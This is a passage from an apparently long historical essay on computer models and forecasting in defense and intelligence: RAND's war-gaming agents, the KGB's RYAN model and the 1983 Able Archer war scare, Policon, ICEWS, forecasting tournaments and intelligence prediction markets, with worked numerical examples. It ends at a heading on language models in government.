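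The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and a model of a regional war did not need an Ivan. RAND's note on release 4.6 lists the system's purposes as assessing military balances, analyzing contingencies and training. RAND's later global war-gaming system was the Joint Integrated Contingency Model. Jones, who had worked on the Joint Staff trial, co-wrote its tutorial for new users, *JICM 3.0* (Fox and Jones, 1998). It is unclear when analysts stopped running the Ivans and Sams, or whether the government ever based a decision on one.

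The Pentagon later lost much of its capacity for this kind of modeling. Congress ordered a study, and Davis wrote the resulting RAND report, *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016). It found that the staffs of the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs could no longer do much detailed modeling of whole campaigns, and that this had hampered the 2014 defense review. But the earlier modeling had serious problems too. Analysts had planned for specific cases, while successive defense secretaries had asked for forces that could adapt to many. A similar complaint had led to RAND's system.

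### Davis on AI in war games

In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010), a paper on modeling and simulation, Davis advised modelers to include qualitative "soft factors", although critics think this makes the work less rigorous, and to take uncertainty seriously from the outset. Davis noted that both went against common practice in organizations. The Ivans had done both, with their grades for prospects and risks and their alternative versions of each leader.

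Davis returned to war games with Paul Bracken, who had reviewed the 1986 report. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help players, and the agents in simulations, understand how uncertain and possibly mistaken adversaries might see a conflict. RAND gave Red's Blue much the same task. They also want the AI to recognize both that escalation can end in a catastrophe with no winner and that a conflict can have meaningful winners and losers. A program that considered only the catastrophe might advise giving in to every nuclear threat, while one that considered only winning might treat nuclear war as one more way to win.

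They discuss families of models, simulations and war games instead of a single system, and decision aids that work with or without AI. They would base the aids on theory, history, earlier war games and exploratory simulations. The case for automated players has changed little since 1983. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defense, favors language models as players because analysts can control them and run hundreds of games in hours. But a language model, unlike an Ivan, has no written rules that an analyst can change.

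## The KGB's computer and the 1983 war scare

In 1979, a year before RAND began writing programs that played Soviet leaders, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, started using a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. In 1981 it also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was about to launch a nuclear first strike. Both efforts were called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, in which the V stands for "surprise". Later writers have often merged them, but the model was a calculation run in Moscow, while the search occupied intelligence officers in many countries. Historians know far more about the search.

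### A score for the Soviet Union

Nearly all the public details of the model come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released part of it in 2015.

According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to follow the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political strength between the blocs. The KGB told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee sent secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

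The program gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. The KGB's experts thought their country was safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB officers had hoped that the score would rise as Soviet technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

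Nobody outside the KGB knows the weights, but a small example with invented numbers shows how much they matter. Suppose Soviet military power is 90 percent of American power, economic strength is 30 percent and political influence is 50 percent. If the military counts for 60 percent of the total and the other two count for 20 percent each, the score is:

0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 70

If the economy counts for 60 percent and the military for 20, the score is:

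0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 46

The first score is the margin the KGB wanted and the second is close to the danger line, though neither country has changed. The score could also fall while the Soviet Union grew stronger, if the United States grew faster.

The KGB could not check the danger line either, because no country had ever launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear power. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, and the model expressed this assumption as a number without testing it. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, which was some evidence against the assumption.

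The board could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo. A partly redacted passage of its report mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no link between the model and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for such a score. It suspected that the leaders would have trusted a computer because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

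American analysts got their most important information on the model in the spring of 1987. The CIA then called the model's existence "likely", and a 1988 intelligence estimate judged the information reliable but incomplete. The board never saw the model's individual elements. To suggest what the model would have shown, it used American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack on them, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. That calculation concerns missiles, so we can infer little from it about a score that included currency reserves.

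### 292 signs of an attack

The search for signs began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told a conference of its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in London and other NATO capitals a standing order. The copy for London listed twenty tasks, such as finding out where leaders would take shelter and how much blood the blood banks held. The KGB estimated that an attack could come seven to ten days after NATO's leaders made a preliminary decision. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new.

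The files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, contain a much longer list, with 292 indicators in five groups: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy. The indicators include activity in the White House parking lot, the handling of the most important documents at the US National Archives, and the mass slaughter of cattle. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces translations of these files.

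Nate Jones, who works at the National Security Archive, a private research group that gets government documents declassified, thinks the full list makes the search look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, the watchers had identified two presidential planes equipped for use in a nuclear war. But Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks some indicators belonged to the time before nuclear weapons, when states needed weeks to mobilize. These were based on the assumption that the Americans would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would, by stockpiling oil and slaughtering herds. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without such preparations.

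In 1986 the Stasi reported that it had covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 percent, though to varying degrees. Covering an indicator meant watching for it, not that anyone had seen it. In the same report, the Stasi admitted that it had no advance access to an American decision to launch, which was what the KGB most wanted. It is unclear whether the two services ever settled how many signs together would mean war, and a Soviet watch officer who saw 20 of the 292 had no known rule for deciding what they meant. The indicators apparently had no ranks or weights, which were the defining feature of the correlation-of-forces model. The American warning system EWAMS at least turned its counts into a probability, though a doubtful one.

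In July 1984 the KGB created a division to collect and evaluate the signs around the clock. It planned 300 posts but had filled only 50 that summer, and it had trouble finding qualified people. The Stasi began its own collection in earnest in February 1985.

### How the requests produced the alarms

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985, gave the best-known inside account of the search. As Jones relates, Gordievsky said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters was then alarmed by their reports and demanded more. The rule about doubtful reports comes from Gordievsky, not from the East German files.

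The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes how this worked in the London station. None of the political officers assigned to RYAN believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to the station's chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent whatever matched the list. In March 1984 the station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. That month a junior officer listening to the BBC sent another urgent message about cruise missiles. When the station passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised it as especially interesting.

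Each step was reasonable by itself. Leaders who feared a surprise attack asked for early signs of one, and officers ordered to find signs reported those they found. KGB reports customarily did not identify their sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that a warning came from a newspaper or that its author did not believe it. Headquarters received similar reports from several capitals that seemed to corroborate one another, although its own request had produced them all, and it then asked for more.

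A report is evidence of a coming attack only if it is more likely to arrive before an attack than in peacetime. Suppose headquarters starts from a 1 percent chance of war, or odds of 1 to 99. It receives five reports and believes that each is independent of the others and three times as likely before an attack. Multiplying the odds by 3 five times gives 243 to 99, a 71 percent chance of war. But if officers would have sent five reports in any case, the reports are just as likely in peacetime, and the chance is still 1 percent. Headquarters could not know which calculation to use unless it knew why the officers had sent the reports.

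Reassuring evidence could also increase Soviet fears of an attack. KGB and Stasi agents inside NATO's headquarters learned its alert procedures in detail. These were meant to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defense, but according to Fischer, the two services simply declared that NATO could use them to attack. Moscow told the London station that a NATO document calling for better communications in a crisis was a significant sign of preparations for a sudden nuclear strike.

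Some intelligence officials saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that they needed to avoid being deceived by the signs. Wolf added a note that somebody had to keep assessing whether events amounted to a crisis.

The evidence for this loop is good but narrow. Much of it comes from one station and apparently from one defector, and the clearest examples date from March 1984, four months after the exercise that made RYAN famous.

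### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the Warsaw Pact invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. On September 1 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

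Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 firmly concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who had handled intelligence for the American air forces in Europe during the exercise, thought this was too complacent and said so in a letter when he retired in January 1989. The board then took up the question, reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its report mentions no interviews with Soviet officials and recommends that the government hold some.

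The board found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. From November 4 to 10 they stopped all flights except intelligence flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. On November 8 or 9, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert at American bases. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it found the depth of their worry hard to gauge. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

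Jones goes further, writing that the Soviets mistook the exercise for the prelude to a real attack. In the essay on the East German files, Jones notes that Able Archer and the maneuvers around it would have set off several of the listed indicators. The United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, participants put on protective suits, and NATO tested a new format for the messages that release nuclear weapons. Soviet officers could have reported these signs, but this doesn't show that anyone did, and the surviving catalog dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise.

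In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak documents to argue that nobody in power believed an attack was coming. By his account, RYAN was still a research and development project in 1983, run by a research institute. Until early 1985, officials regularly called it a "problem" to solve rather than an operation. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the KGB had not yet made the central decisions about it.

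The reactions Miles found to the exercise were calm. East German officers knew its script in advance, and wrote that the nuclear part reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave it barely more than a page. Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best-placed spy at NATO, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but on November 15 it discussed only domestic business. In interviews after the Cold War, Soviet generals and officials denied having expected an attack.

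Miles makes a strong case against the story that a warning system nearly set off a Soviet first strike, but the word "RYAN" is ambiguous here too. The unfinished project in these documents was a computer system for sorting the signs, and the search for signs did not depend on it. As Miles notes, the KGB had sent its instructions to some stations in February 1983, and an officer in London could alarm Moscow with an ordinary cable. Soviet leaders could therefore have been afraid before the computer system was finished. Miles also does not discuss the 40,000 weighted elements or the score of 45, which belonged to a model that the board believed had been running since 1979.

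The case for a near war has a larger gap in its evidence. No RYAN report from November 1983 has turned up in the East German files. Miles reports that nobody has found the telegram about American bases in any archive, and that KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember it. Miles thinks Gordievsky probably misread rumors from KGB sources, an explanation the historian Mark Kramer proposed.

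The date the Soviet alert ended is also disputed. Miles puts it at November 9, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, and argues that leaders who feared a disguised attack would not have relaxed at that moment. The argument is good if the date is right, but the board says the flights were suspended until November 10 and the alert was over by November 11, which would mean that the Soviets stayed on alert through most or all of the danger period.

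Soviet testimony is no easier to use. The board cites a report that Sergei Akhromeyev, then one of the most senior Soviet generals, called war "imminent" in 1984. In a 1991 interview that Miles quotes, Akhromeyev said that the General Staff had not thought so and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to impress the West. The first remark reached the board secondhand, and in the second he was defending the institution he had served. The board also believed that only a few Politburo members discussed security, so the minutes of a full meeting might reveal nothing. Miles answers that most of the people Andropov would have consulted from his sickbed later denied the scare. Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

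Overall, the evidence indicates real anxiety in Moscow and an alert in some air units. It gives little support to the claim that the Soviet Union came close to launching its missiles, and almost none to the claim that a computer was the cause. Fischer, who was once "mesmerized" by Gordievsky's cables, now thinks the Soviets were nervous but not terrified.

Records that could change this judgment are still closed. Scholars have never had general access to the KGB's archives. The British intelligence assessment of Able Archer was still secret when Miles wrote, though Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee that produced it, has said it was more reassuring than the American one. The government has withheld many details of the Soviet alert from the board's report, along with the names of sources. Without those names, readers cannot judge the passage about a preemptive attack if the score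 fell below 40.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with Miles but questions how much Able Archer could reveal even if the Soviets stayed calm. The Warsaw Pact had watched the exercise in earlier years and knew it well, so it was a weak test of how leaders would behave in a surprise crisis. Torigian suggests that an incident on September 26, 1983, may reveal more. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a mass of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles reads the incident as a sign that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack. It is also an example of officers overruling an expensive machine, the opposite of automation bias.

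### What survives the dispute

The disputed account of 1983 has been used as a warning about AI. In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank writes that the superpowers came close to accidental war largely because the Soviet Union relied on software built on false assumptions, and he asks what will happen as the Pentagon adopts AI.

Blank's account combines the computer model with the spies' search for signs of war. He counts the 292 indicators among the model's 40,000 factors, but neither the board's report nor the East German essays show that the indicators were inputs to the score, and Miles reports that the list was not final until 1986. Blank also puts the score at 45 by 1983, while the board gives that figure for 1984. These changes make it seem that a computer gave its worst reading, based on the spies' reports, just before the exercise.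 Blank then describes the indicators as "flashing red" in Moscow that November, but historians have no RYAN report for that month.

Blank's claim that RYAN amplified fears the Soviet leaders already had is better supported, because the London cables show how it could do so. That lesson holds however close the world came to war. If the board is right, the alarming reports Moscow had requested made frightened leaders more frightened at a dangerous time. If Miles is right, the leaders stayed calm because they had better sources, such as Rupp, and because many of them distrusted the system. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, observed that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet computers deserved the same suspicion. On either account, RYAN itself did not correct a mistaken fear.

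The KGB could have improved the system without knowing whether the West was planning an attack. Officers could have stated their sources and doubts in each cable. Analysts could have recorded how often a blood drive or a full parking lot occurred in ordinary months, which would have shown that most of the signs meant very little. Moscow did demand reports even when there was nothing new, but an officer who saw headquarters praise the story about blood donors knew that it wanted alarming reports.

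The board drew its main lesson from the American side, complaining that analysts had settled on one strong conclusion in the 1984 estimates and explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Soviet talk of war is propaganda and a 20 percent chance that the fear is real. Ignoring a real fear might help start a war, so that mistake counts as 100 units of harm. Answering propaganda with a changed exercise and a reassuring message counts as 5. The expected harm of ignoring the talk is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the expected harm of reassurance is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The government should therefore reassure Moscow even though it thinks the fear is probably fake.

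This advice is sound even if Miles is right about 1983, but the KGB could have defended RYAN with the same argument, since even a small chance of a surprise attack justifies watching a parking lot. The reasoning becomes dangerous when the precaution can do great harm if the fear is mistaken. For example, if one side puts its nuclear bombers on alert, the other may think it is preparing to attack. When Soviet aircraft went on alert in November 1983, Perroots advised against raising American readiness. The board called this decision fortunate, but said it was made without knowledge of the wider signs of Soviet fear.

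The board believed that RYAN became less urgent from the middle of 1984, when KGB officers in London and Moscow began to find the orders ritualistic. But the KGB set up the new division with its 300 posts at that time, and Fischer concludes that the effort was still growing. Both may be true, since the KGB may have kept hiring after its worry had faded. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said that RYAN had been reduced to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. In September 1987, RYAN's monthly report on indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack covered NATO's elimination of intermediate-range missiles. The KGB ended the program in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

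## Political forecasts put to the test, 1982–2015

In 1982, the CIA began using a program by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that forecast how political disputes would end. The agency called it Policon and later Factions, and a CIA analyst, Stanley Feder, checked its forecasts against events. Over the next three decades, American agencies paid for several other kinds of forecast and for people to score them. The sponsors of EWAMS had never managed to get its forecasts scored. Many of the scores were good, but they rarely persuaded officials to use the forecasts.

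### Five actors and a fuel subsidy

An analyst using Policon chose one disputed issue and laid out its possible outcomes on a scale. Experts on the country then rated every group that could affect the result on the position it was arguing for, its power to persuade the others if it tried its hardest, and its interest in this issue compared with its other business. The experts supplied all the political knowledge, and the program calculated how the bargaining would go.

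Suppose a foreign lender wants a country to end its fuel subsidies. On the scale, 0 means keeping every subsidy and 100 means abolishing them all. The ratings below are invented, and an actor's weight is its power multiplied by its interest.

| Actor | Position | Power | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | 0 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Army | 20 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| President | 50 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
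| Exporters | 80 | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Finance ministry | 90 | 40 | 90% | 36 |

The program first finds the weighted median, the position that would beat any other in a two-way vote where actors with more weight cast more votes. This is the point at which the running total of weights, added in order of the actors' positions from 0 upward, passes 100, half of the full 200. The unions and the army bring the running total to 80 and the president brings it to 140, so the median is the president's position, 50.

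The program then calculates whether any actor would gain by challenging another. Suppose the army tries to pull the president down to 20. Each actor backs the position closer to its own, with a strength equal to its weight times how much closer that position is. Here the difference is 30 points for every actor. The army and the unions back 20 with 80 × 30 = 2,400, and the other three back 50 with 120 × 30 = 3,600. The army's chance of winning a fight is 2,400 out of 6,000, or 40 percent.

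But the president might not fight. The program treats an actor's interest as the chance that it will resist, so this president gives in 40 percent of the time. If a win is worth 30 points to the army and a defeat costs it 30, then, leaving aside the program's adjustment for each actor's appetite for risk:

expected gain = 0.6 × (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30) + 0.4 × 30 = 8.4

The army gains nothing by doing nothing, because the president already holds the median position and has no reason to move. It therefore challenges the president, who is stronger but may not care enough to resist. If the president gives in, the median falls from 50 to 20. The program repeats this calculation for every pair of actors, from each actor's side, and updates their positions each round until the issue is settled.

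If the experts had put the president's interest at 90 percent, the army's expected gain would have been about −5, and it would have left the president alone. Results from real ratings can be just as sensitive. In one of Bueno de Mesquita's published cases, ten European countries disagreed over whether emission standards for medium-sized cars should start in 4, 7 or 10 years. Scholz, Calbert and Smith reprint the ratings in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. The weighted median before any bargaining is 7 years, but lowering Greece's interest from 70 to 60 would raise that median to 10.

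### Right 90 percent of the time

According to an article from the Hoover Institution, Feder said that the CIA had tested the program on "scores of issues" before the events happened and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, gives the same percentage for more than 1,700 cases, but he concedes that most of the reports do not explain how accuracy was measured.

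Kesten Green, who studies forecasting methods, objected in 2002 that the program might only have been reproducing what the government analysts who supplied the ratings already knew. By Feder's own account, those analysts were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored a finer measure in the same evaluation. The program hit the "bull's eye" about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the program was right. If the figures are sound, they answer Green's objection, because a precise forecast is more useful to a negotiator than a roughly correct one. But they all come from Feder's evaluations inside the agency and depend on what he counted as a bull's eye.

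Feder's comparison also lacked a simple rule for the program to beat, but a later test on 162 European Union decisions included one. The political scientist Christopher Achen predicted each outcome by taking the weighted average of the starting positions (44.8 in the subsidy example) and ignoring the bargaining. On a 100-point scale, the median error was about 14 points for this average and about 20 for Bueno de Mesquita's model.

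Bueno de Mesquita objects that he built the model for disputes in which actors can coerce one another, whereas the European Union's members trade favors over many years. He therefore selected 37 issues on which the Union had no existing policy to fall back on, because he expected harder bargaining there. Even on these, his old model had an average error of about 29 points, against 19 for the simple average. A new model, which adds a rating for how firmly each actor holds its position, reduced the error to about 17, though he had no real data on firmness for these issues and gave every actor the same score. This is a modest improvement on the simple average, and it doesn't show that the program the CIA used was accurate.

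Outsiders also had trouble examining the old program because Bueno de Mesquita could not publish its code, which his former company owned. He said that his papers gave enough mathematics for others to rebuild something close. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defense science agency, rebuilt it and reproduced his published results fairly closely, after working around errors and contradictions in the papers. They found no public description of how he questioned the experts, whose ratings the forecasts depend on. Still, the model has had striking successes. One was a forecast published in 1984 that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president.

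Feder thought the method fit poorly with the CIA's culture. In a passage quoted in Bueno de Mesquita's *Judging Judgment* (2010), he explains that the agency regarded an analyst as "someone who writes reports" and people who used models as "methodologists". It is unclear which decisions, if any, a Policon forecast influenced.

### Countries at risk

Policon needed experts to rate the actors in each dispute. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group that grew out of a project begun in the mid-1990s, used statistics on whole countries instead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers outbreaks of instability worldwide from 1955 to 2003, including civil wars and the collapse of democracies. Its model distinguished, two years in advance and with more than 80 percent accuracy, the countries that became unstable from those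 that stayed stable. It used only a few facts about each country, such as its infant mortality, whether its neighbors were at war and its type of government, which mattered most.

Suppose that 4 of the world's 160 or so countries are about to become unstable, and that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the unstable countries and 80 percent of the stable ones. It will flag about 3 of the 4, along with about 31 countries that will stay stable. Someone still has to study those 34 countries. The United States Institute of Peace noted that the accuracy of such models had led people to question their role alongside expert judgment.

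DARPA returned to crisis warning in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crises and international crises. Software coded the news reports, a job people had done for EWAMS. Before the work began, DARPA set targets for forecasts of cases that the builders had not used to fit their models. Several contractors entered the first phase. Lockheed Martin's set of models met the targets, and its development continued. EWAMS had faced no such test before DARPA presented it to warning officers.

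DARPA set targets for precision and recall as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of predicted crises that happen, and recall is the share of actual crises that the model predicted. Both matter because accuracy can be high simply because crises are rare. In a Canadian study of 25 countries, Tikuisis, Carment and Samy divided two-year periods into half-months and found crises in about 6 percent of the country-half-months, or about 72 of the 1,200 in each period. Suppose a model predicts 60 crises and gets 30 of them right. Its precision is 50 percent and its recall 42 percent. With 30 false alarms and 42 missed crises, its accuracy is still 94 percent, the same as if it had never predicted a crisis. The Canadian model was usually more than 90 percent accurate, but Tikuisis and colleagues judged its precision and recall too low and too inconsistent.

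Long-lasting crises can also inflate a model's score. An insurgency under way in March will probably continue in April, so predicting it takes little skill. Officials most need warning of new insurgencies, but a model has far fewer outbreaks to learn from.

ICEWS was meant for the staffs of the regional military commands. Ward et al. (2012), who belonged to the large team that built it, call its forecasts "highly accurate and timely". Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* adds that commanders could use it to allocate resources and track the results. Neither source names a commander who reallocated resources because of a forecast. In 2011 the magazine WIRED criticized the system for missing the Arab Spring. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), written by some of the modelers, answers that the project covered only Asia at the time. That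 is a fair defense of the models, but it also means that the Pentagon had chosen which region to cover before the trouble began. The Office of Naval Research took over the funding from DARPA and continued it through 2013.

### Scoring the experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring people's forecasts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers predictions by 284 specialists about politics and economics one, three and five years ahead. Specialists working in their own field had trouble beating both specialists from other fields and simple projections from base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The study did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although reviewers claimed it did.

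Tetlock was also skeptical of game theory, on which Bueno de Mesquita's models rest. He cited a contest in which the *Financial Times* asked readers to guess a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected everyone else to do so, they would all choose 0, but the average guess was about 19 and the winning guess was 13. Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers wanted a prize and feared a tie, so a sensible player might well have guessed above 0. Both men agreed that the way to settle such disputes was to have rival methods publicly forecast the same questions and compare the results.

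The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a competition of this kind from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project.

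*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament, during which 199 questions closed. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The most effective training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2 percent, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

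The second-year Brier scores below add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice the usual score for a yes-or-no question. Always forecasting 50 percent on such questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
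| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone were barely better than a coin toss when a question opened. Superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last week. Teams helped more than training did, apparently because members shared news and explained their reasoning. People who wrote more comments to their teammates tended to forecast better. The benefits of training and teamwork remained after the researchers controlled for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

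The superforecasters' scores did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if the first-year scores had been luck. But the researchers put all of the top 60 in elite teams, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done alone or in ordinary teams. Part of their lead came from skill, and part probably came from working with other strong forecasters.

Training had a smaller but lasting effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. The Good Judgment Project also used an algorithm to combine its forecasters' probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records.

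Slides from Parus Analytics, the consulting firm of event-data researcher Philip Schrodt, give superforecasters' accuracy as 80 to 85 percent and describe it as similar to that of the Task Force and ICEWS models. The comparison is loose because the volunteers answered a wide mixture of questions, while the models predicted particular kinds of crisis. A question about Berlusconi's resignation and a forecast of civil war two years ahead can differ greatly in difficulty.

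### What the agencies kept

The intelligence agencies also ran their own forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts could trade on a classified network from 2010. Using points rather than money, they traded contracts that paid out if, for example, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A contract's price showed the probability that traders gave the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. The tournament's forecasts, made by members of the public, were more accurate still.

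Hardly anyone who wrote intelligence reports used either source. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. None of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include results from the tournament's method in a finished report. The tournament reached analysts' daily work most clearly through the Good Judgment Project's training material, which the agencies circulated to them.

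Like EWAMS, which needed another office to take over from DARPA, the market needed one to take over from IARPA. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of the market but later gave it back. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency should not run a finished system, and funding ended in 2020. One interviewee said that no one took responsibility for the market because everyone shared it.

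In the interviews, 60 percent of the professionals pointed to bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having nothing to gain from using the forecasts. Some thought managers feared having their mistakes recorded. Officials' lack of interest came up in 56 percent of the interviews, and 48 percent of the professionals said too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. One former skeptic had assumed the forecasters were bored people without real jobs. Only 8 percent blamed difficulty of use, and the same share blamed the lack of an explanation for each probability.

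These percentages need careful interpretation. The researchers' main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, and they inferred from the answers why the old ones had failed. They counted an answer toward an explanation if any one of the three thought it fitted. Many interviewees had earlier ties to forecasting projects, so they knew the history well but were perhaps less likely than other officials to think the forecasts deserved to be ignored.

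One interviewee made a serious case against the forecasts, arguing that high-stakes decisions seldom depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent. Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. If an ambassador should evacuate an embassy when the chance of an attack is above 30 percent, it determines the choice. If evacuation is easy enough to be worthwhile at 5 percent, both estimates lead to the same choice. Tournament questions had to have answers that a judge could score, but nobody chose them to tell an official whether a risk had crossed a threshold for action. Another interviewee complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful."

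The interviewees' favorite remedy was a powerful sponsor. One suggested putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, because other offices would then want their own work to have the same reach. Of those asked, 60 percent agreed that analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. Nine years after the tournament ended, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, were still making the case for crowd forecasting to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

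## Language models in government advice, 2023–2026

American intelligence agencies collected crowd forecasts that scored well, but hardly anyone read them. Language models have spread through the same government without any public score. Graham (2026) reported in September that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, had more than 2 million users in one week. The figure shows how popular the portal is, but not how good its answers are or whether anyone asks it for advice on foreign policy.

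### Deployed tools, trials and plans

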